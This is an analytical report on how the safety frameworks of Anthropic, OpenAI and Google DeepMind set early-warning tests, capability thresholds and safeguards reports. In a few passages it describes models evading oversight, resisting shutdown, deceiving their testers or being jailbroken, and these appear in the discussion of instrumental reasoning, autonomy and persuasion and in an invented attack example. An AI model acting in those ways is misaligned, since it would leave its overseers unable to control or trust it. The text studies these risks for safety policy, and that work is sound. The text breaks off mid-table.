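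## Early-warning evaluations and safety buffers

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer notices in time that a model is nearing it. But developers test their models at intervals, and a model can keep improving between tests. Anthropic described the practical difficulties in its first RSP. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so a new model may be a large step up from the last. They can test a model partway through training, but this takes effort. A serious test may also take a long time, because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it a little further for the task). Meanwhile, the model may pass the threshold as the main training run continues.

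The tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic noted that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. An unfinished model may do badly because it has not been through the later stages of fine-tuning, and a finished one may refuse to help with a dangerous task it is able to do.

All three companies responded by trying to get warnings earlier. An **early-warning evaluation** is a test meant to give a warning while the model is still below the capability threshold. The gap between the warning and the threshold is the **safety buffer**. Google DeepMind calls the point that triggers the warning an **alert threshold**.

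Anthropic measured such a gap in **effective compute**, which counts better methods as well as extra computation. If a developer uses twice as much computation and its new methods are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic planned to track it through the model's performance, such as how well the model predicts text held back from its training data.

Training computation grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. A developer that increases both equally, with no change in methods, therefore reaches a sixfold increase in computation with a model only about 2.4 times as large.

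### A 2023 paper with authors from all three companies

The idea of early warning is older than the three frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published four months before the first RSP, advised developers to study weaker models before starting a large training run, because these "might provide early warning signs". The weaker models could come from earlier runs or from experiments leading up to the new one. The developer would use the results to forecast what the planned model could do, then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying, the developer could delay or pause the run, change its training methods or settle for a smaller model.

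Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests that ranged widely in difficulty, so that researchers could see a capability approaching a dangerous level, which they could not do with tests that only a dangerous model can pass.

Using smaller models for early warning has a serious limit. Some capabilities appear only at a larger scale, so testing smaller models gives no sign of them, and performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it gets better. Early warning works best for capabilities that improve steadily with scale.

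Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Another was Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals team later advised Anthropic on the RSP. The paper also thanks participants in two February 2023 events, including a workshop on tests for dangerous capabilities that one of the OpenAI authors helped organize. People at all three companies were therefore working on the idea months before any of them published a framework, so the companies more likely drew the concept from a common source than borrowed it from any one company.

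Google DeepMind has a stronger claim to the name "early warning evaluations", which it probably developed from its own work. It titled its post about the paper "An early warning system for novel AI risks", and a year later it made "early warning evaluations" a named component of its framework. When it announced the framework, it pointed to its recent research on a future "early warning system", which included ways to judge how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

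In between, Anthropic wrote of "warning signs" in the RSP, and OpenAI's beta had a section on "early warnings", with the phrase in quotation marks. The phrase is too common to trace to a source. METR had also recommended tests that give early warning, and OpenAI knew METR's text, because the beta links to it when it mentions Responsible Scaling Policies.

### The first numerical rules

Shevlane and colleagues gave no figures for how often to test or how early to warn. Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish any. Under RSP 1.0, it had to test for the dangerous capabilities of the next ASL after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

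The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just too early for a warning. The next test comes at 396 units, four times as much, and gives a clear warning. Effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 600, so training can continue while the testers finish.

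With a threefold buffer, the tests would give a warning only from 200 units. If Anthropic tested the model at 199 units, it would not test again until 796, past the danger point of 600.

If a warning came before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them.

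OpenAI chose a shorter interval. In the beta, it promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including every time effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

OpenAI set no numerical buffer but relied on forecasts, because many safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to put in place. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach High in any risk area, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there. In one of the beta's example scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and now project that cyber risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then halts that model's training until it has sufficient safeguards.

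Anthropic also promised internal forecasts before each training run, but said they were "not hard commitments" and served only to inform people such as its executives and board. OpenAI's forecasts, by contrast, could trigger obligations. A developer can make a forecast before the model exists, so it can give more notice than a test, but it is also easier to dispute.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has the longest interval of the three, at sixfold. Each set of early-warning evaluations would have a "pass" condition, and passing would be a warning that the model might reach a CCL before the next round.

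*Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) described the sixfold rule as applying to the computing power used to train a model. The word "effective" makes the rule broader than that, because better algorithms can trigger a test even if the developer uses no more computing power.

Anthropic's sixfold figure was the size of its safety buffer, while Google DeepMind's was the interval between tests. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" but did not say how large it would be. It would have to be more than sixfold to cover the interval between tests.

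The last column of this table shows how many tests each compute rule would require if a developer had just tested a model and then increased effective compute a hundredfold.

| Framework | Increase that triggers a test | Longest time between tests | Safety buffer | Tests during a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | More than twofold | No fixed period | No number | 6 |
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | Fourfold | Three months | Sixfold | 3 |
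| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning | No number | 2 |

OpenAI's twofold rule requires tests at about 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level. Anthropic's fourfold rule requires them at 4, 16 and 64 times that level, and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule at 6 and 36. OpenAI's rule requires three times as many tests as Google DeepMind's for the same growth.

The time limits can matter more than the compute rules. If the hundredfold increase took two years at a steady rate, effective compute would grow tenfold each year and take about seven months to grow fourfold. Anthropic's three-month limit would always trigger testing first, and the company would run eight rounds of tests instead of the three required by the fourfold rule alone. The fourfold rule would trigger testing first only if effective compute grew more than fourfold in three months, or more than 256-fold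 a year. Its main use is to catch sudden jumps, such as the start of a much larger training run.

Google DeepMind probably drew on Anthropic's rule, directly or through a shared source. Both companies combined a compute trigger with a separate three-month trigger for fine-tuning, and both used the term "safety buffer". A company working alone could easily have used a single trigger or a different period. Google DeepMind also cited Anthropic in its framework, though not for this rule. Both companies used the number six, but for different things, so it adds little evidence of borrowing.

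The evidence that OpenAI borrowed its rule is weaker. The beta version of its framework came out three months after the RSP and used effective compute as a trigger without defining the term. Anthropic had also suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute for its higher safety levels. But doubling is an obvious interval, and OpenAI's rule has no three-month limit or numerical buffer.

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish a numerical rule, but its advisers at ARC Evals may have suggested the numbers.

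### The retreat from fixed numbers

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after thirteen months, explaining in the RSP 2.0 changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". To set a sixfold buffer, a developer has to know how a model will perform at six times its current effective compute and what level of ability would make it dangerous. Anthropic replaced the fixed number with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance.

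It also extended the time limit from three months to six. The shorter limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. At the steady growth rate in the example above, this change would cut the number of tests over two years from eight to four.

Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but now used it in a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this description if either its performance on automated tests in the relevant risk areas had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

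For a model that needed comprehensive testing, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic also included a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or modified it through one of the company's own fine-tuning products, and made it more dangerous. But it admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

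Anthropic's reason for giving up the number is convincing, since a precise buffer would have implied knowledge that nobody had. But the change also removed a check, because the first RSP had required the board to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic replaced these prespecified tests with an overall argument, partly because its best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

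Google DeepMind removed both of its numbers four months later. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The new version replaced the "pass" condition with the clearer term "alert threshold" and kept the safety buffer, still without giving its size. It said the company might test more often or move the alert threshold if rapid progress made the buffer inadequate.

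OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The change log lists twelve key changes but does not mention this one. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". If that is right, training compute is a less reliable sign of when to test, but OpenAI did not give this as its reason for dropping the rule.

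Version 2 ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, some systems for internal use, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Each covered model takes automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's alert threshold differs in that a model should reach it while still some way below the capability threshold.

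OpenAI kept some early warning in other forms. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it chooses a point during development to test the model. It also begins work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. For example, it warned about Astra in August 2026, before any release.

The three companies gave up fixed numbers within six months of one another, but there is little sign that they copied this change from each other. Anthropic stopped specifying the size of its buffer but kept its compute interval. Google DeepMind dropped its interval and kept its buffer, for which it had never specified a size. All three probably had the same difficulty measuring progress towards a threshold, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have read Anthropic's explanation before publishing their own revisions.

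### How alert thresholds work now

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.0 of its framework, it still described early-warning evaluations as "core" to its risk assessments. Version 3.1 describes in more detail when the company runs them.

Google DeepMind carries out a "critical capability assessment", built around early-warning evaluations, before the first external release of a new frontier model. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. During the tests, staff try to give the model suitable software tools and enough computing power to show what people could realistically build with it.

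A model should trigger the alert threshold if it might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next assessment. The threshold need not be a test score, because Google DeepMind may also use expert judgment and other information. For automated AI research, the company can look at how much its models speed up its own work, since it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

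Google DeepMind gives later versions of the same model a lighter check first. It compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, using information such as size and general benchmark scores, and may also run shorter forms of the early-warning evaluations. A new version needs another full assessment before external release only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gains could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

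This approach suits a company that releases frequent updates, because staff can concentrate on the versions that need closer testing. But it works only if the lighter check detects dangerous changes, and general benchmarks may miss an improvement in a narrow skill such as planning laboratory work. The old rule would have required a full round of tests after three months of fine-tuning, whether or not anyone had noticed an improvement.

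Anthropic has moved further from fixed triggers, and its current RSP has no compute interval. Anthropic reports on its models' risks at regular intervals and publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For automated research, it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible, but it has not set any.

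When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company works out how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response plan. If the model still seems far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. Anthropic's first RSP also allowed for false alarms, but the company had to write new tests and update its public policy, with the board's approval, before it could resume a paused training run. Google DeepMind's published framework gives no values for its alert thresholds, so the company could change one without revising the framework.

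## Thresholds for autonomy, automated AI research and persuasion

All three companies have covered biological weapons since the first versions of their frameworks. They have agreed less about models that can survive and spread without human help, do AI research, or manipulate people.

### Autonomous replication

In May 2024, Google DeepMind gave the most concrete definition of autonomous replication. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company worried that someone could misuse such a model on a large scale, because a shortage of resources would no longer limit the model.

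Each company's first framework had a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic set a low one, placing a model at ASL-3 if it showed early signs of autonomous ability. OpenAI set a higher one. In the beta text archived by AGORA, a model reached Critical in the "Model autonomy" category if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past the company's security. A model that could only rent a server or complete a small freelance job rated Medium, which still allowed release. ARC Evals is a plausible common source for the concern, since it advised Anthropic on tests for this ability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cited its work.

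Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies gave up these thresholds. Anthropic did so first, turning its threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches a checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that abilities at that level did not call for the ASL-3 standard.

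Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy domain in February 2025. The main text of version 2.0 gives no reason. The same version added two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", which partly overlap with the dropped domain. A model reaches the lower threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. The remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the higher threshold, this monitoring is no longer enough, and the company did not yet have a remedy.

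Autonomy level 1 concerned people misusing a model that could spread, whereas the new instrumental reasoning thresholds concern a model that acts against its operators. The earlier risk does not require stealth, since a model could rent servers for a criminal openly. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also labelled the instrumental reasoning thresholds "illustrative" and did not tie them to any rule about acceptable risk.

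OpenAI split its autonomy category into three parts in April 2025. AI Self-improvement kept binding thresholds. Long-range Autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which OpenAI is still studying. OpenAI said that its accounts of how these two abilities could lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough for closer tracking. It also narrowed its definition of replication, which now covers only models that can resist shutdown and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm, without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. OpenAI would treat a model's ability to spread by hacking, for example, as a cybersecurity risk.

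The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects the claim of immaturity. It cites RepliBench, a new replication benchmark, as a sign that models were already close to replicating, and argues that it is unsafe for a company to prepare only for dangers it can describe in detail. In OpenAI's defence, autonomy still affects some binding rules. A model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, partly because a model that is also autonomous might get around OpenAI's monitoring. But the framework would not automatically require safeguards for a model that could replicate but had no High ability in a tracked area.

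Each company may well have reconsidered the threshold for its own reasons, although the order of events would also fit OpenAI imitating Anthropic. Anthropic said its bar was too low, while OpenAI said it did not understand the threat well enough. Their replacements for the threshold also differ.

### Who was first on automated AI research

AI that can do AI research is a concern because it could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous capability. Google DeepMind was the first to name a category after AI research, in May 2024, followed by Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. The order is different if judged by the categories' definitions, because OpenAI's autonomy category included AI research from the start.

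| Date | Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | New, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a working codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Fully autonomous AI research, such as finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Significantly faster research at a leading lab, such as three times the pace of algorithmic progress | Full automation of AI research at a fraction of human labour costs |
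| October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Significant advances in AI development | No separate level |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2.0 | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice the rate | Full automation at a competitive cost |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Full automation of entry-level AI research | Dramatic acceleration of effective scaling |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
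| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Replacement of all its research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress | No separate level |

In OpenAI's 2023 autonomy category, AI research was the only criterion for the High level and one of three for Critical. OpenAI warned that a fully autonomous AI researcher "could set off an intelligence explosion". It published a threshold for automated AI research five months before Google DeepMind and ten months before Anthropic, which says it added its own in 2024.

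Google DeepMind was the first to make AI research a separate category. OpenAI later did the same, perhaps influenced by its rivals, but it gave two other reasons. It said that self-improvement posed a distinct danger, an acceleration that would be hard to track, and that it required different tests from other kinds of autonomy.

Anthropic split its threshold in two in March 2025, nearly two months after Google DeepMind published version 2.0, which also had two thresholds. But Google DeepMind put acceleration below full automation, while Anthropic put the automation of junior work below dramatic acceleration. A company copying Google DeepMind's pair would probably have kept the order. Both companies have since used a doubled rate of progress and a cost condition, but doubling is an obvious choice, and any such threshold needs a cost condition because a model far more expensive than human researchers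 will not speed up much research.

The companies also justified the threshold differently at first. Google DeepMind treated AI research as a misuse risk, in which a malicious group might use a model to build more powerful ones. Anthropic feared that progress would outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and thought automated AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

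In September 2025 Google DeepMind moved closer to the concerns of the other two companies. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, pointed out that a model at these levels might also act without direction while helping to develop other AI systems. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a weaker rule, listing only stronger security as a safeguard at the High level for self-improvement. Protection against outside thieves is of limited help when models are used internally, which is where a company would do most of its automated research.

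### Measuring a faster rate of progress

Companies can measure automated research by the work a model can do or by how much faster the field moves. Anthropic uses both in its current RSP. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and the following conditions hold:

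- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the rate, a year would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

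On the same figures, Google DeepMind's 2024 example, a tripled pace of algorithmic progress, would raise efficiency 27-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3). With the usual threefold growth in computing power, the total gain would again be 81-fold. On these assumptions, Google DeepMind did not make its threshold any easier or harder to reach when it changed its example to a doubling of overall progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a far more extreme fivefold speed-up, which would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9) if 2024 had brought the usual ninefold gain.

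Anthropic's threshold deliberately excludes one case in which AI tools double the rate of AI progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without the tools, but they keep it at the usual speed. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The company wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

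Google DeepMind's comparison with historical rates has the same gap. OpenAI's High threshold mostly avoids it because it is based on how much help each researcher gets. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch judges that this threshold is not too high, since models below it are not frightening in this respect. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the 2024 baseline, arguing that OpenAI's staff were already close to the threshold in April 2025 when compared with researchers in 2021.

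Thresholds based on observed progress also give a late warning. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation of model every four weeks. According to the same commentary, if the company waited several months to confirm that pace, at least three generations would pass before it recognized that a model had reached Critical. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent, but that threshold is also very high. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind narrowed its lower threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress to one that "has been used" to do so, which makes later recognition more likely.

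Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" lets the company decide earlier. It relied partly on expectations about future models when it disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. OpenAI still treats self-improvement as a binding category, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from the same month, includes tests for the High level.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's five criteria

Of the three companies, only OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework. It graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost. In the copy archived by AGORA, a Low model could produce content about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium model could match a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and might sway elections. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

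OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached Medium in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, OpenAI could not have released a model that was still rated High after safeguards.

The removal followed from OpenAI's five new criteria for Tracked Categories. OpenAI partly credits these criteria to Meta's framework, published ten weeks earlier with four criteria.

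| Meta (2025) | OpenAI, version 2 | What OpenAI's criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| None | Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Catastrophic | Severe | A plausible way to cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Net new | Harm that nobody could cause in the same way, or as cheaply, with existing tools such as those of 2021 |
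| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy |

The wording of several definitions is also nearly the same. Together with the acknowledgement, this makes the criteria one of the clearest cases of direct borrowing in any of the three frameworks, though the source was a fourth company. Similar language soon appeared in an industry document from June 2025, in which the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described extreme risks as having a credible pathway to harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

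OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. It said it would handle the rest outside the framework by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered responses from specialists in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals, such as children, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks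 less priority just as their models approached them. The timing is consistent with Bogen's concern but does not establish OpenAI's motive.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the change. The researcher said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapons attack. Persuasion also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots helped people question conspiracy theories.

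Harm to individual children is serious, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes it. OpenAI's former Critical level for persuasion raises a more difficult objection. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that a company may reasonably leave out harms that people can correct later, but people influenced by an extremely persuasive model might not want to correct anything. The model might even convince its testers that it was harmless. Usage rules and investigations of misuse would do little about either problem.

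Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for **harmful manipulation** in version 3.0. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company called the threshold exploratory because research on the subject was at an early stage. Flynn and colleagues presented it as a product of Google DeepMind's own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

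There is little sign that Google DeepMind took its threshold from OpenAI's beta. OpenAI had compared a model's output with human writing and conversation, while Google DeepMind looks for changes in people's beliefs and behaviour over a series of interactions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, may have had more influence. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess.

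Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed about some features of the risk. Google DeepMind wrote that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself. It used these points to justify a fairly modest level of security, whereas OpenAI cited the need for social solutions when it removed persuasion from its framework.

Google DeepMind also presumably knew about OpenAI's decision, because version 3.0 links to OpenAI's April announcement. Anthropic has never had a separate threshold for persuasion. If the companies generally imitated one another, OpenAI's category should have spread during its sixteen months in force, or its removal should have discouraged Google DeepMind from adding one. Neither happened. The companies may still have copied particular features, such as a testing method or a type of report, but that would be weak evidence about how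 they chose which dangers to cover.

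## Separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it could help an attacker do without safeguards, and on whether its safeguards would work. Anthropic began requiring a separate report on each question in October 2024, and OpenAI did the same in April 2025. A **capability report** covers whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a **safeguards report** describes the safeguards in place and the evidence that they are sufficient.

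### Why two documents

Capabilities and safeguards need different tests. Testers measure what a model can do by removing its safeguards and trying hard to get dangerous help from it. They test the safeguards by leaving them on and attacking them. A test that mixes the two can mislead, because a low score on a weapons exam could reflect either missing knowledge or refusals to answer. Refusals don't protect against someone who steals the model and can train it to stop refusing.

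The documents also go out of date for different reasons. Every new model needs new capability tests, but a company can often use the same filters and monitoring staff for several models. OpenAI expects most of its deployments to need few new safeguards. But a safeguards report can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed, because someone may discover a new way around the filters.

The disadvantage is that neither report alone is enough to decide whether to release the model. A more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, so somebody has to read the two reports together. Anthropic has since moved to Risk Reports, which it says will explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards "fit together".

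### An imagined model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help someone with an undergraduate biology degree make a known biological weapon. The numbers in this example are invented.

Testers give the unprotected model an automated exam on solving laboratory problems. The company decided in advance to treat a score of 60% as a warning sign, and the model scores 72%. Because an exam is only a rough measure of how much the model would help in practice, the company also asks 100 volunteers with biology degrees to plan a harmless project that calls for similar skills. Ten of the 50 volunteers who may use only a search engine succeed, compared with 28 of the 50 who may also use the model. In the capability report, the company presents both results and warns that better prompting might raise them. It concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

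The company can still release the model if the safeguards are good enough. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a classifier that screens the answers. In tests, the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and the classifier blocks 95% of the answers to the rest, so 0.5% of dangerous requests succeed (10% × 5%). An attacker who needs 40 useful answers, at about 200 attempts each, would have to send about 8,000 requests, nearly all of which would be refused or have their answers blocked. The company's monitoring staff should notice the account sending them and close it.

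This calculation assumes that the attacker has to rely on luck. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the protections, might need only 40 requests and could make them in a day. So the safeguards report must also cover how hard it is to find a jailbreak and how fast the company would respond to one. Suppose that hired experts find one after 60 hours of work, and that the company usually takes two weeks to discover and fix such a problem. An attacker could finish long before the fix, so the company might offer the model's full biology skills only to vetted researchers until it can respond faster.

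If the company had simply repeated the exam with the safeguards on, the score would have fallen from 72% to less than 1%, and the model would have looked safe. The exam contains ordinary questions, so it would not have revealed the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's reports in RSP 2.0

Under version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic had to write a Capability Report after each comprehensive round of testing. Besides the fourfold and six-month triggers, the Responsible Scaling Officer could ask for a round. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. The assessment had to include:

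- a convincing account of the most likely and most serious threats, covering who might attack, by what route, and which missing skills the model would have to supply;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked those skills, with a check that low scores did not come from a badly designed test;
- an attempt to get dangerous help from a model without its safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have;
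- an informal forecast of how the results might change before the next round.

Anthropic then had to argue in the report that the model was far enough below each threshold. It expected that it might be unable to do so for a substantial period, when it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

A model in that position needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each standard that applied. For the biological-weapons threshold, this meant one report on deployment and one on security. The deployment report had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help, and that Anthropic would promptly find and fix any weakness. Anthropic also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was still operating within the accepted level of risk. The security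 report had to cover likely thieves, the company's defences and its plans for audits. Anthropic expected this level of security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both kinds of report. Anthropic said it would "likely" seek feedback from internal teams and outside experts before a high-stakes decision. In other cases, the feedback served mainly to improve its methods. Before going ahead, the two executives had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not require either body to approve the decision. The executives also had to reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

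Anthropic promised to publish summaries of both reports, without sensitive details, when it deployed a model. Most employees would also see summaries, and a smaller group would see nearly complete versions. If it did not release a model to the public, Anthropic expected to share details of the tests with a US government agency instead.

Anthropic said it introduced the reports because collecting all the evidence in one place would give decision makers a fuller picture of the risk and make it easier to get feedback. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that "safety case methodologies" inspired its new ways of assessing capabilities and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This influence explains why both reports had to make an argument rather than just list results.

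Anthropic wrote the rules for the two reports in almost the same words, which apparently led to a mistake. Under the rules for approving safeguards in version 2.0, the board would receive the "underlying Capability Report". Anthropic changed this to "Safeguards Report" in version 2.1.

### OpenAI's Scorecard and its replacement

In December 2023, OpenAI had planned a different kind of document, the **Preparedness Scorecard**, a table of the beta framework's risk levels before and after safeguards. OpenAI said it would measure both by running the same evaluations on different versions of the model. In the sample Scorecard, an imaginary model can complete some freelance jobs with help but none once the safeguards are on, and its autonomy risk falls from Medium to Low. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would keep the Scorecard up to date and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory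 Group, the company's leadership and the board. Independent auditors would check the evaluations.

In version 2, OpenAI called rerunning the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach". It did not explain the flaw in detail, but the imagined exam above shows one likely problem. Another is that some safeguards work outside the model. A company can check customers' identities and ban people who misuse its products, but neither measure would change the model's exam score.

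OpenAI now prepares a Capabilities Report on every model the framework covers before deploying it. The report contains the results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them, such as doubts about a test's reliability. The Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group considers all the available evidence, because OpenAI believes a model may be capable of more than any one round of tests shows.

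If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI then writes a Safeguards Report on the planned deployment. It first works out how the deployment could lead to severe harm, then chooses safeguards for each route, a way to measure how well they work and the minimum result required. The report must describe the routes, the safeguards, their effectiveness and any important limitations of the evidence. It must also estimate the **residual risk**, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

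To show that malicious users could not cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on any combination of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. Possible evidence includes how much effort expert attackers need to break the protections, how quickly OpenAI fixes new jailbreaks, and whether a tester can open many accounts undetected. OpenAI has separate claims for a model that might cause harm on its own, such as that the model lacks the access it would need.

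The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers the model's abilities, the harm they could cause, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework sets no numerical limit for acceptable residual risk, so the decision depends largely on the group's judgment.

The group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without consulting it. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

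### The two procedures side by side

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
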